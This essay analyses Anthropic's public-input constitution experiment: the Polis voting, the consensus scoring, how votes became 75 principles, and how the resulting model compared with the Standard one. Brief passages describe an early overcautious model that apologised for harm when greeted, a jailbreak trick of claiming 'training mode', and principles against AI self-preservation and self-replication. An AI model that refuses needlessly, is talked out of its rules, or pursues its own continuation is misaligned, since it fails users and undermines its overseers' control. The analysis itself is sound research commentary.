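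The missing comparisons matter because participants left the forum more favourable to AI. Chang and colleagues report that the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, by between 4 and 9 percentage points. An AI company would welcome that result, and a slanted briefing could produce it, but so could accurate information or familiarity with AI. The share of participants who had used a chatbot also rose between the surveys, by 7 to 12 points, so some people seem to have tried one for the first time.

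The other changes are somewhat reassuring. American and Spanish participants became over 11 points more likely to agree that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data, and the statement that gained most among Germans was about privacy and data security. A briefing designed to sell chatbots would be unlikely to have had these effects. Participants in every country rated the event at least 8 out of 10, but people can enjoy an event without being able to tell whether its materials left out a good argument.

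There is less evidence on automated moderation. When researchers introduced an AI system into an online discussion elsewhere, the comments represented opposing perspectives more evenly, but they contained less supporting argument and emotion, and the range of distinct viewpoints hardly grew. If Stanford's platform has a similar effect, it would help quiet people be heard but weaken the exchange of reasons that justifies holding a forum. This is only a possibility, because the two settings differ.

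Enforcing civility can make deliberation less representative. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* points out that deliberation requires both respectful conversation and the representation of diverse voices. A filter that treats some ways of speaking as rude more readily than others would promote respect at the expense of representation. Stanford's platform flagged potentially offensive language and let participants review it, which is milder than deleting it. Meta did not run groups with human moderators alongside the automated ones, so the forum provides no direct comparison of the two.

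### What a vote records

Polis avoids these problems because participants never talk to one another, but this also leaves less to interpret. Connor argues that its developers have redefined consensus as a pattern that a computer finds in people's votes, rather than something people reach by talking. She cites Rogier de la Rive Box, who led a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up. The software had identified a consensus, but he could see "no substantive connections" between the statements in it, and he thought real consensus required people to discuss the matter in person.

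The complaint applies less strongly to Anthropic's exercise, since a list of rules for a chatbot does not need to form a single argument. But a looser version still holds, because people can vote for "AI should be fair" while disagreeing about what a fair response would be, and Polis records this as agreement. Anthropic accepts the point and suggests showing participants examples of model behaviour, or asking them to judge particular cases. It also says letting participants deliberate could produce a more reflective result.

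Meta's briefing explained more about how chatbots work, and its proposals were more specific. Rating whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations means judging a recognisable design decision, while voting for a chatbot to be respectful leaves nearly all the decisions to the developer.

The two methods could work together. The Computational Democracy Project recommends running Polis before a citizens' assembly, arguing that whoever frames the topic has a huge influence over the options the assembly considers. The organisation has an interest in recommending its own software, but the suggestion suits this case. Two of Anthropic's seed statements asked whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, or individual liberty above collective welfare. Anthropic left both out because the opinion groups did not agree on them. A forum could have discussed these statements,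 giving people arguments on each side and time to explain what they feared.

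## Turning votes into training principles

In its policy memo, Anthropic says only that the submissions "were then consolidated" into a constitution. The researchers had 275 statements and a table of votes, and they needed a short list of instructions that a model could use to compare responses. They kept the statements with the broadest agreement, merged those that overlapped and reworded the results, which left 75 principles. Because Anthropic released the votes, anyone can trace individual statements through these steps, and a few were not handled as the published account would suggest.

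### Two opinion groups

The average participant voted on only about 38 of the 275 statements, or 14%, so most of the table of votes that Polis worked from was empty. Polis fills the gaps with averages, which pull people who cast few votes towards the middle of its map of opinion. To correct for this, it drops anyone who cast fewer than seven votes and moves others who cast few votes outwards on the map, according to Small and colleagues.

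To draw the map, principal components analysis finds the direction along which people's votes vary most, then a second direction that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. Each participant is placed on the map by their position along these two directions. The map can leave out a lot of information. In the Taiwanese consultation on Uber, the two directions captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes, so the map left out more than 70% of it.

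Polis then applies k-means clustering. The algorithm places a chosen number of centre points on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Two groups fitted Anthropic's data best. Anthropic reports 708 people in Group A and 386 in Group B. The total of 1,094 is higher than the 1,002 participants, probably because the chart uses raw data that includes people Anthropic later removed as invalid.

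To find the statements that set a group apart, Polis compares how likely the group's members are to vote a certain way with how likely everyone else is. If 60% of Group A agreed with a statement and 20% of the others did, the ratio would be 3. Anthropic charts the five statements that best separate its two groups, which voted very differently on them, but does not name the groups or say what kind of view each held. In the Uber consultation, by contrast, one group plainly favoured Uber and the other opposed it.

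The issues that Anthropic had expected to be controversial were not what mainly divided its participants. On each of the 21 seed statements, including those about free speech, historical injustice and conspiracy theories, the two groups' rates of agreement differed by at most ten percentage points.

### The consensus score

Anthropic ranked the statements by group-aware consensus (GAC). For a statement *s* and a set of opinion groups *G*, the formula is:

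GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*), multiplied over every group *g* in *G*

P(agree | *g*, *s*) is the estimated chance that a random member of group *g* agrees with the statement. With two groups, the score is one group's agreement rate multiplied by the other's. It is 1 if everyone in both groups agrees, and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. Anthropic's cut-off turned out to be 0.723. The table applies the score and cut-off to three invented statements, assuming the groups have 700 and 300 members and everyone votes.

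| Statement | Group of 700 | Group of 300 | Everyone | GAC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% agree | 80% agree | 87.0% | 0.720 | Fails |
| Second | 86% agree | 85% agree | 85.7% | 0.731 | Passes |
| Third | 95% agree | 60% agree | 84.5% | 0.570 | Fails |

The first statement is more popular than the second but fails because the smaller group likes it less. The third fails by a wide margin even though more than five in six people support it.

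If both groups agree with a statement at the same rate, the score is the square of that rate, so the cut-off amounted to about 85% support in each group. The score also depends on how many groups Polis finds. A statement with 85% support everywhere scores 0.72 with two groups, 0.61 with three and 0.44 with five. Scoring each statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group, rather than by the product of the rates, would avoid this and still protect small groups.

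*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". This is right in that every adopted principle had the support of most people who voted on it, but a bare majority was not nearly enough. The seed statement on prioritising the needs of marginalised communities was supported by 55% of those who voted on it, but scored only 0.31. A minority could block a principle much more easily than it could get one adopted.

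Small and colleagues do not use the plain share of agree votes in each group. They add one to the number of agree votes and two to the total:

P(agree) = (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes)

A group that has not yet voted on a statement gets an estimated agreement rate of one half. If nine of the first ten voters agree, the estimate is 10/12, or 83%, instead of 90%. This adjustment stops a statement from reaching the top of the ranking on a few early votes, and it makes little difference once many people have voted.

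Anthropic appears to have used the plain share instead. One participant's statement asked for an AI that was open and honest and went along with the conversation "without filter". In one group 56 of 68 voters agreed, and in the other 33 of 37 did. The statement passes with the plain shares (a score of 0.734) but not with the Polis estimate (0.710). It is in the Public constitution as principle 72.

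Passes matter more than this correction. They count in the total but not as agreement, so an unsure voter lowers the score as much as an opponent does. The seed statement about respecting non-Western perspectives failed, with 179 people agreeing, 17 disagreeing and 18 passing. "The AI should be kind" succeeded, with 164 agreeing, 19 disagreeing and 9 passing. Among those who took a side, support was about the same, at 91% and 90% respectively. The first statement failed because more people were unsure about it. Uncertainty may be a good reason to leave a rule out, but it is different from public rejection. Anthropic says it did not analyse which statements people tended to pass on.

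### Where the list stopped

GAC ranked the statements but did not determine how many to keep. To set a cutoff, Anthropic counted the distinct ideas in its own Standard constitution, where a single principle may contain several ideas and some ideas recur, and found 95. Two people then separately split the public's statements into distinct ideas, resolved their differences, and took statements from the top of the ranking until they also had 95 ideas. The lowest-scoring statement they included had a GAC of about 0.723.

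Anthropic matched the two lists partly because it had not changed its training algorithms and thought they were more likely to work on a constitution of similar length and density. Matching also made the models easier to compare, because a much longer public list could have changed a model's behaviour through its length alone. This is a sensible experimental control but an arbitrary way to represent public opinion, because how many of the public's ideas were included depended on how many ideas Anthropic had put in its own document. Anthropic says there was no "true" reference point for the threshold.

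Many statements scored close to the cutoff, so its exact position mattered. The median score was 0.70. "The AI should know and respect all religions" scored 0.722 and was excluded, while a statement that the AI does not have definite answers to everything scored 0.725 and was included. In the larger group, 67 of 80 voters agreed with the religion statement, and if one more of the 80 had agreed, it would have scored 0.733. Since each participant saw only a fraction of the statements, chance could easily have reversed the two outcomes.

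GAC scores alone did not decide which statements were included, either. "AI should cite the sources of the information it is providing, when possible" won support from 111 of its 117 voters and scored 0.91, one of the higher scores. No principle in the Public constitution calls for citations, and the closest one encourages users to look at other sources. "The AI should speak all languages" scored 0.80 and is also missing. Perhaps the researchers decided that both were about the model's abilities rather than its values, or worried that a model trained to prefer citations would invent them. The paper says only that Anthropic took the top statements.

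Anthropic lists some of the statements that missed the cutoff. It gives four examples with low overall support: that AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, that it should not give advice, that it should have emotion, and that it should be an ordained minister. It also gives two examples that divided the opinion groups, both seed statements, one prioritizing the common good and the other individual liberty.

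The votes do not fit this description of the last two statements. In one group, 57% supported the common-good statement and 56% the liberty statement. In the other, 62% and 58% did. Both groups were divided over these statements, to almost the same extent. The statements contradict each other, but majorities of both groups supported both, so both would have entered the constitution under simple majority rule.

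### Merging and rewording

Anthropic lists about 70 statements that it merged into 34 principles. For example, six statements about harm became three principles: the AI should discourage self-harm and not show people how to do it, it should not encourage users to hurt themselves or others, and it should cause no harm itself. The other 41 principles apparently came from one statement each. Three people worked through the statements separately and then agreed on the result.

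Anthropic merged duplicate statements because it did not know how training would work with a long and repetitive constitution. It also did not want to count an idea several times merely because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. But repetition can show what people care about. If ten participants independently ask for an unbiased AI, we learn something about its importance to them that the agreement rate on a single statement would not show. Anthropic conceded that keeping the duplicates would in some sense "have better preserved majority opinions" and said it was not sure it had made the right choice.

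Merging also produced sentences that nobody had voted on. One principle favours the response that most encourages acceptance of people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds. Participants had voted on shorter statements, such as one about accepting all religions and economic backgrounds. They would probably have supported the longer version too, but only the shorter statements have consensus scores. Readers can't use the published list to check this case, because it seems to give the wrong original statements for the principle, repeating two about asking the user for clarification.

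The last step was to rewrite each statement in the form that Constitutional AI uses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic tried to change as few words as possible. It had asked participants for rules in the "AI should" form because they found it clearer.

Even a light rewording changes what a rule does. "The AI should not lie" is a prohibition that a response either breaks or doesn't. An instruction to choose the most truthful response only ranks two responses, so if both are misleading, the less misleading one wins. Rewording can also make a rule stronger. "The AI should admit to flaws" sounds like a request for honesty when the AI has made a mistake. Choosing the response that is "most clear about admitting to flaws" favours the one that admits more, even when there is nothing to admit. Two of the 75 principles, on instructions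 for self-harm and help with unlawful acts, keep a flat ban by adding a sentence that begins "Do NOT choose".

Anthropic considered keeping the public's statements as written and asking the model to choose the response most consistent with each one. This would have required less editing and kept prohibitions phrased as prohibitions. Anthropic decided against this because it knew the existing style worked in training.

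### What the agreement means

Anthropic measured disagreement with a polarisation index, which it calculated for each statement:

PI = 1 − | agree votes / all votes − disagree votes / all votes |

If 80 people agree, 10 disagree and 10 pass, the index is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. An even split gives 1, and unanimous agreement or unanimous rejection gives 0. Passes can make a statement look more divisive than it is, because they shrink the agree and disagree shares and so bring them closer together. If 40 people agree and 60 pass, the index is 0.6 even though nobody disagrees. Anthropic therefore also calculated an adjusted index by multiplying the first by the share of votes that were not passes, which here gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

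The median was 0.25, or 0.23 after the adjustment. If nobody passed on a statement, 0.25 means that 87.5% voted one way and 12.5% the other. Anthropic concluded that participants tended to agree about how chatbots should behave, and suggested that public participation in AI development "could potentially transcend partisan divides".

The evidence for the second claim is thin. Anthropic did not analyse the votes by party or any other trait, so the figures cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats agreed. The first claim is true of the statements as people wrote them, but many of those were so general that it is hard to imagine anyone objecting.

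The votes show how much depends on wording. "The AI shouldn't be censored at all" was one of the most divisive statements: 391 people agreed, 483 disagreed and 106 passed, for an index of 0.91. But 89 people agreed and only 4 disagreed with the statement about an AI that is open and honest and talks "without filter". Taken literally, the two statements mean much the same thing. Most voters probably read the second as being about candour, and the vote doesn't show whether they would want an unfiltered answer to a dangerous question. Small and colleagues noticed a similar effect in Taiwan, where opponents of Uber rejected the statement that taxi drivers had bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

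People also tended to disagree on statements that settled a particular case. The statement that the AI should not give financial advice split them 103 to 101. But some fairly specific rules had broad support. Hardly anyone opposed the one about citing sources, and 104 of 120 voters agreed that the AI should refuse to help with unlawful acts. Anyone could check whether a response follows either rule. The consensus was therefore partly substantive, but the median index does not distinguish such rules from statements like "The AI should be reliable."

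Anthropic concedes that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. How much this matters depends on what the principles are for. Broad wording is a minor fault if they are meant to record values that Americans share, since shared values are usually broad, but it is a serious fault if they are meant to give the public control over what a chatbot does, because it leaves the model that compares the responses to determine what respect or fairness requires. Anthropic suggests having participants judge particular cases, which would also show how much the public had settled if researchers recorded how often people agreed with one another and with the model.

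### Weights, priorities and conflicts

Anthropic gave the principles equal weight, though it acknowledged that people probably care about some more than others. Constitutional AI applies the principles one at a time, so a value has more influence when more principles express it. Even after merging, eight of the 75 principles are about truth, accuracy or misinformation, while one is about people with disabilities. Truthfulness therefore guides about eight times as many comparisons as accessibility does. Nobody asked participants whether they wanted this emphasis, though they may well have.

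Anthropic considered keeping all the statements and drawing each one more often the higher its GAC. This would have changed little for the statements that passed. The highest score was 0.96 and the lowest to pass was 0.723, so the most popular principle would have come up at most a third more often than the least popular. Agreement is also a poor measure of importance. A voter may agree both that an AI should be friendly and that it should not endorse torture, but care far more about the second.

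A ranking would have captured this, and Anthropic came close to collecting one. Its team debated until the launch whether to use All Our Ideas, a platform where people choose which of two statements they prefer, and abandoned a working prototype at the last minute. Small and colleagues, who built Polis, say that All Our Ideas is better at ordering ideas that people generally agree with but prioritise differently, which describes most of what Anthropic received. Polis was better suited to gathering the ideas, so Anthropic could have used Polis first and then All Our Ideas. The 75 principles form 2,775 pairs, and the same number of votes as participants cast on Polis, 38,252, would have covered each pair almost 14 times.

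Priorities matter most when principles conflict. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, principle 72, on talking without filter, favours the response that explains how, while principle 66, on unlawful acts, forbids it. The model applies only one principle to each comparison, so it never weighs the two against each other. Over many comparisons, the preference model learns a compromise that depends on how many principles support each side and how often they come up. Anthropic merged duplicates to control the length and avoid arbitrary weights, but doing so therefore also affected how conflicts were resolved. Anthropic writes that choosing between conflicting principles "will need much more human input and care".

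Other ways of building the list would have their own drawbacks. Anthropic could have let each opinion group choose principles in proportion to its size, which would have given Group B about 26 of the 75. That would preserve what a minority cares about most, but it would also include rules that most people oppose and add to the conflicts. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public set the aims and experts work out the rules for meeting them. The public would then only have to agree broadly on general aims, but the experts would gain much of the discretion that Anthropic's method leaves to the model.

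## What the American sample chose, next to Anthropic's own principles

Some form of the word "harm" appears in 19 of the 58 principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude, but in only five of the public's 75. Anthropic wrote its principles for a training method that uses them to reduce harm and relies on human judgements for helpfulness. Participants were invited to pick rules for a chatbot, so they described everything they wanted from one, including that it be intelligent and polite and ask for clarification when a question is unclear.

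### How much the two lists share

Anthropic estimates that the two constitutions share roughly 50% of their concepts. Working separately, the researchers labelled each principle by hand with a one- or two-word summary, such as "objectivity", and looked for overlaps. They then agreed on the doubtful cases, which included the public principle about sexual harassment. The Standard constitution has no principle specifically about it, but one favours the response that is "least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful", and the researchers called this a borderline match.

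Anthropic published the lists with the matching principles in bold, so readers can dispute individual decisions. The overall figure is uncertain because it depends on what counts as a match. The researchers treated a public principle about contributing "to the good of humans" as similar to one of Anthropic's about an AI that "only has desires for the good of humanity", although the first is about what a response does for people and the second is about what the AI seems to want. By that standard, the public principle about asking for clarification arguably matches Anthropic's principle against making unsupported assumptions about the user.

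About half of the public principles clearly match one in Anthropic's list, which agrees with the researchers' figure. The share rises to about two-thirds if near misses are included. About 60% of Anthropic's principles clearly match a public one, partly because Anthropic's list is repetitive, with six principles containing the word "harmless".

Some of the overlap also came from Anthropic's own constitution, from which it had adapted the seed statements behind five of the shared principles. One of these, on human rights, was among the two examples of similar principles that Anthropic gave when it announced the results. Removing all five would lower the overlap only slightly, from 50% to about 46% of the remaining 70 principles.

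### What the public emphasised

Anthropic's researchers named four differences between the lists, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

The clearest difference is that the American sample's principles put more stress on objectivity and impartiality. Ten similar statements from participants on the subject passed the consensus cutoff, and the researchers merged them into four principles. One favours the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic", and another favours information that "reflects all sides of a situation". No principle in the Standard constitution calls for presenting several sides of a question. The nearest one discourages the model from implying that it has opinions of its own, which a model could satisfy by declining to discuss the subject.

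Truth is also more prominent in the public list than in Anthropic's. Five of Anthropic's principles mention honesty or accuracy, always alongside other qualities. Anthropic's only principle devoted to false information is about conspiracy theories.

The public constitution puts more stress on accessibility, but only in two principles. One favours responses that are adaptable and accessible to people with disabilities, and the other favours clear and concise answers. If training samples the principles evenly, these two would guide fewer than 3% of the model's comparisons. Still, the Standard constitution doesn't mention disability, although its principle against discrimination lists language, religion, national origin, property and birth. In its policy memo, Anthropic argued that public input could reveal "potential blindspots" in the design of AI models, and disability is probably the best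 example in the two lists.

The researchers also found that over half of the public principles encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's Standard constitution focuses more on discouraging bad behaviour. By a rough count, about 45 of the 75 public principles (60%) describe something the response should be or do, compared with 21 of the 58 in the Standard constitution (36%), or 25 (43%) including principles that both encourage and discourage. But some of the difference may come from Anthropic's rewording, which seems to have turned the participants' prohibition on lying into an instruction to be as truthful as possible.

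The fourth difference is that participants seem to have written most of their principles themselves, whereas Anthropic borrowed many of its own from published texts. The conference paper names one exception, a principle that closely follows the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics by favouring the response least likely to injure a human being or, "through inaction", allow one to come to harm. At least four more borrowed principles came from the seed statements. Those on torture and slavery, human rights and universal equality go back through Anthropic's constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the one against being "threatening or aggressive" goes back to DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot.

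### What Anthropic included and the public did not

Anthropic grouped its 58 principles by source. The table gives the closest public counterparts to each group and the main ideas that have none.

| Source of Anthropic's principles | Number | Counterparts in the Public constitution | Ideas without a clear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 8 | Equality, fair treatment, no torture or slavery, privacy | Rights to work, rest, education, healthcare and a part in government |
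| Apple's terms of service | 4 | Honesty, privacy, lawfulness, identifying itself as an AI | None of importance |
| Non-Western perspectives | 4 | None | All four |
| DeepMind's Sparrow rules | 11 | No threats, insults or conspiracy theories | Medical, legal and financial advice; claims to have a body or a life history |
| Anthropic's research on harmless responses | 16 | No toxicity or racism; politeness; not condemning users | Suitability for children |
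| Anthropic's research on the AI's own aims | 15 | No threat to humanity, no ruling over people, serving human good | Self-preservation, self-replication, emotions, personal identity |

The four non-Western principles are close to duplicates of one another. They favour the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience, a non-Western cultural tradition, someone with a non-Western education, or someone from a less industrialised, rich or capitalist culture. The nearest public principle encourages acceptance of people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds, but it doesn't cover how a response would sound in another culture. The seed statement on non-Western perspectives would have partly filled the gap, but it missed the cutoff. Most of the people these principles protect live outside the United States and so had no vote, which is a limit of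 consulting a single country.

Anthropic's three principles on professional advice discourage the model from giving the impression of medical expertise, specific legal advice or financial advice, though each allows general questions on its subject. Participants considered a seed statement against acting as if giving "official professional advice" and broader statements against giving financial advice or any advice, but none made the cutoff.

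Suppose a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure medicine. Anthropic's principle would favour explaining in general terms how the drugs interact, without telling her what to do. The public principles would favour an accurate, helpful answer if the model is confident in it, and one of them would add a suggestion to check other sources. Many users would prefer the public's version, but it is riskier because a model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right.

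The two lists differ most on the AI's own aims. About a quarter of Anthropic's list covers this subject, including principles against the AI showing a desire for power, an interest in self-preservation or concern for its own continued identity. A chatbot in 2023 could do little to pursue such aims, so Anthropic's staff were probably thinking about more capable systems. The public list has principles against controlling people and threatening humanity, and one favouring the response with "the least jealousy towards humans", but nothing on self-preservation or self-replication.

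Merging similar statements made this gap look wider than it was. Some participants were worried about what an AI might want, which is also the main subject of Anthropic's fifteen principles. One wrote that the AI should not have "the ambition to rule or lead humans", and another that it should not "wish to eradicate humans". After the researchers combined these statements with similar ones, the resulting principles covered only what the AI does, namely controlling, ruling or leading people and acting to eradicate them.

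Participants were less willing to adopt rules about how human or submissive a chatbot should seem. Seed statements that it should not act as if it had a human identity and that it should be obedient to the user both missed the cutoff. Anthropic's own list, by contrast, discourages the model from implying that it has feelings, relationships or a gender, and favours responses that indicate "a preference for being obedient". The public did want the AI to identify itself as an AI and not deceive anyone, which is compatible with enjoying a chatbot that has a personality.

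### What only the public asked for

Several public principles concern everyday chatbot use. Some favour responses that ask for clarification when the question is unclear, acknowledge more than one correct answer, admit to flaws, or encourage the user to look at other sources. Others favour the response that is most creative, "as smart as possible" or "more convenient". These are in tension with Anthropic's own list, which favours responses that indicate a preference for "avoiding unnecessary capabilities and powers". A cleverer answer does not necessarily give an AI more power, but the model that compares the responses has to make that distinction itself.

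Other principles reflect specific worries. Participants wanted the response that is "least scary", the one most likely to promote good mental health, and the one least likely to help with scams. One principle, which has no equivalent in Anthropic's list, favours a response that treats AI as a tool and does not dismiss "the human process of creativity, credibility, and learning". It seems to be about the value of people doing their own work, a common concern once students and artists began to worry about ChatGPT.

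Another, surprisingly technical principle favours the response that is not "easily led astray from rules through tricks", such as a user claiming that the chatbot is in training mode. People use such tricks, known as jailbreaks, to get round a chatbot's restrictions. The participant who proposed the rule must have heard of them, which fits a sample that Anthropic had screened for familiarity with generative AI. The Standard constitution lists many kinds of harmful response but has no principle about users who try to talk the model out of its rules.

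A few public principles add almost nothing because they leave the model to supply its own idea of a good response. They tell it to choose the response with "the most good qualities", or the one that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". Broad principles can work, though. Anthropic found that one about being harmless and ethical "worked remarkably well" in training, and that longer, more specific ones tended to work less well. But the broad principle also named toxicity, racism, sexism and illegal or violent behaviour, so the model had some idea of what to look for.

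### Principles that conflict

The public list contains subtler conflicts than the one between talking "without filter" and refusing to help with unlawful acts. If a user with advanced pancreatic cancer asks about his chances, the most truthful response may not be the least scary. If a student asks for a finished essay, the most helpful response may be to provide it, but respect for the human process of learning favours helping her write it herself. If a user says he plans to stop taking his antidepressants, the principle borrowed from Asimov favours trying to dissuade him, while the principle on human autonomy favours leaving the decision to him.

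The public's principles on objectivity can conflict with each other. If asked whether vaccines cause autism, a model could present the arguments on both sides or explain that the evidence shows they don't. The principle on reflecting "all sides of a situation" could support the first answer, but the principles on facts and misinformation support the second. People who vote for balance are probably thinking of questions such as abortion or taxes, where they expect reasonable disagreement, though the principle as written covers every question.

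Anthropic's list also has conflicts. One principle favours a response implying that the AI has desires only for the good of humanity, while another favours a response that avoids implying it has any desires at all. A response in which the AI says it wants to help people does well on the first principle and badly on the second.

Anthropic settled some conflicts within single principles. Its three principles on professional advice each add that general questions are fine. Three others favour harmless or ethical responses but warn against sounding preachy, accusatory or condescending. Anthropic added these warnings after finding that models trained on its principles sometimes became judgemental or annoying. The participants had not seen a model fail in this way, though one of their principles opposes judging and condemning users. None of the 75 public principles contains an exception, and a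 couple rule exceptions out by calling for objectivity "regardless of topic" and manners "in every scenario". The 140-character limit on statements probably contributed to the lack of exceptions.

### The missing political statements

Anthropic's seeds included six openly political statements, and none of them reached the Public constitution or the published list of merged statements. Several of the six have a milder relative among the principles that passed:

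| Political seed statement, shortened | Nearest principle in the Public constitution |
|---|---|
| Prioritise the needs of marginalised communities | Be accessible to people with disabilities |
| Address historical injustices and systemic biases | Treat everyone equally well |
| Protect free speech, even for harmful or offensive content | Go along with the conversation "without filter" |
| Put the common good above individual rights | Encourage the common good |
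| Put individual liberty above collective welfare | Respect human autonomy |
| Act in support of democracy | None |

The public principles mostly endorse values without saying what should be given up for them. The list favours both the common good and human autonomy, but participants could support each without deciding which should take priority. Similarly, making a chatbot accessible to disabled people takes nothing obvious from anyone else, while prioritising marginalised communities implies that other people come second. Democracy is harder to explain, since few Americans would say they oppose it. Perhaps some voters supported democracy but disliked the idea of a chatbot acting on its behalf.

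One would expect this from a rule that requires very broad agreement. People who disagree about affirmative action can agree that a chatbot should describe the debate fairly, so the rule removes their positions and keeps their shared wish for balance. The rule may therefore explain both the prominence of objectivity in the Public constitution and the absence of political commitments. This result has some merit for a product that people of every political persuasion use. The conference paper cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that are "widely held to be fair" and not try to program the true moral theory into machines.

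But a chatbot still has to respond when the list doesn't cover a question. If a user asks for a joke about a religious minority, the model must weigh free expression against offence, and participants did not agree on how. Its response then depends on whichever general principle it applies, and on pre-training and human feedback data that the public never voted on. Leaving a dispute out of the constitution therefore leaves the decision to the developer, usually without anyone noticing.

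Anthropic did not need broad agreement for its own list, so it could include principles that many Americans would dispute. One discourages "microaggressions" (small, often unintended slights against members of a group), and another concerns how a response would sound to people from less capitalist cultures. Both would probably have failed the public vote.

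## Training a model on the public's principles and testing it

Anthropic trained two models about the size of Claude Instant, its smaller and cheaper chatbot at the time, so that the team could work quickly and stay within its computing budget. The Public model was trained on the 75 principles from the Polis exercise, and the Standard model on the 58 that Anthropic's staff had written. The two performed almost identically on most tests, but the Public model showed less social bias and handled controversial questions differently.

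### One document changed

Both models had the same pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They also shared the same human feedback on helpfulness, prompts for harmlessness training, number of training steps and random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. Anthropic reasons that any difference between the models must come from their constitutions. To check that the training had worked, it also tested Claude Instant 1.2, the version it offered to the public. That model has the same size, architecture and pre-training as the other two but has extra product features, so it is only a rough point of reference.

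Changing the constitution can cause a difference between the two models that doesn't reflect the content of the principles. Replacing even one principle changes which responses are preferred during training, which affects what the model learns afterwards. The two models would have come out slightly different even if the second constitution had only paraphrased the first. Training several models on each constitution with different random seeds would have shown how much they vary by chance. The published comparison has one model per constitution, so a small difference between them is hard to interpret.

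The team's first attempts produced what Anthropic calls "annoying" models. One responded to "hey" by apologising for its previous responses, which it described as inappropriate and harmful. The preference model, which scores responses during training, had learned from so many comparisons about harm that it rewarded harmless responses far more than helpful ones. Anthropic reduced the weight of those comparisons until human evaluators found the balance acceptable. This mattered because Anthropic was deciding how strongly the principles the participants had chosen would count against helpfulness.

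Anthropic also trained both models on the same set of prompts, which it later called "likely a mistake". The prompts came from its work on harmful responses, and some of the public's principles have little to do with harm. Suppose a prompt asks how to pick a neighbour's lock and the principle for that comparison favours accessibility for people with disabilities. Neither response is likely to be more accessible, but the judge model must still choose one, and the chatbot learns nothing useful from that choice. Anthropic noticed the problem too late to fix it, so the results probably understate what the public's principles could do, especially the ones about everyday use.

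### Knowledge and mathematics

Anthropic first used two common tests to check that training on different values had not damaged the models' general abilities. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law, and GSM8K has word problems in primary-school mathematics. The table gives these scores with the human ratings, which come from a separate test.

| Model | MMLU, correct answers | GSM8K, correct answers | Helpfulness, Elo score | Harm, Elo score |
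|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 72.3% | 85.6% | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 0.0 ± 8.9 |
| Standard model | 72.4% | 85.2% | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 73.2% | 86.4% | 0 (baseline) | 0 (baseline) |

The Public model got one fewer question right per thousand on MMLU and four more per thousand on GSM8K, and neither difference matters. In a separate post on the difficulty of evaluating AI systems, Anthropic warns that models are increasingly likely to have been trained on MMLU questions. That makes the scores a poor measure of absolute ability, but it hardly affects this comparison because both models were pretrained on the same text.

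### Social bias

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks information. In an example from *BBQ*, UK Government BEIS's guide to running the test, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart. The question is which of them was not comfortable using the phone, and the correct answer is "Can't be determined", rather than the grandfather or the grandson. Some versions of each question include the missing information, so a definite answer is correct. According to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), the benchmark has 58,492 questions covering nine dimensions, such as age, religion and disability, and two combinations of them.

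The Public model scored lower for bias than the Standard model on all nine dimensions, and lower than Claude Instant 1.2 on six. The gap between the Public and Standard models was widest for disability status and physical appearance. Anthropic suggests that the public's principle on accessibility may explain the result for disability. This is plausible, but no public principle mentions physical appearance, and the closest is one against bullying.

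A lower score can also come from a model that declines to choose more often. For questions that lack the necessary information, *MASCRDM* (2026) gives the formula as:

bias score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2*r* − 1)

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model correctly answers that nobody can tell, and *r* is the share of its other answers that match the stereotype. Suppose two models each pick the stereotyped person in 75% of the cases where they name anyone. The first names someone in 40 questions out of 100, so its score is 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20. The second names someone in only 20, so it scores 10 and appears half as biased, although it picks the stereotyped person just as often when it names someone.

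On these questions the second model is better, because declining is correct. But it may also decline when the passage does contain the answer. If the passage added that the grandson had never used the app, "Can't be determined" would be wrong. The paper gives bias scores without the accuracy figures that would show whether the Public model does this. The Public model did decline more often than the Standard model on a different test, about political opinions. *Silenced Biases* (2025) suppresses refusals in one of Meta's Llama models and compares the model's BBQ scores with and without them. Applying this method to the Public model would show how much of its advantage came from declining.

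The nine dimensions are not independent tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than nine fair coins all landing heads, which happens once in 512 tries. All nine scores come from one pair of models, and a general tendency to decline would lower them all together. BBQ also uses multiple-choice questions, while people talk to chatbots in prose. *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias* (2025) found that a model's free-text answers do not always match its multiple-choice results.

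When Anthropic announced the experiment, it cautiously described the result as "a clear but small difference in bias". The conference paper made a stronger claim, presenting bias reduction as a benefit of public participation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* goes further, describing the Public model's "equivalent, or even superior, performance" as a step towards more democratic alignment. The evidence for "superior" comes mainly from one benchmark, BBQ, on which the public constitution produced a less biased model. That is encouraging, but it can't show that public authorship was the reason, because the two constitutions also differed in length, subject and tone, and company staff could have written a constitution with the same features as the public one.

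### Political opinions

OpinionQA measures whose political views a model's answers resemble. It uses questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compares the model's answers with those of different groups of Americans, scoring the similarity from 0 to 1. Both models resembled self-described liberals more closely than self-described conservatives. The differences were small but statistically significant, and the choice of constitution did not measurably change them.

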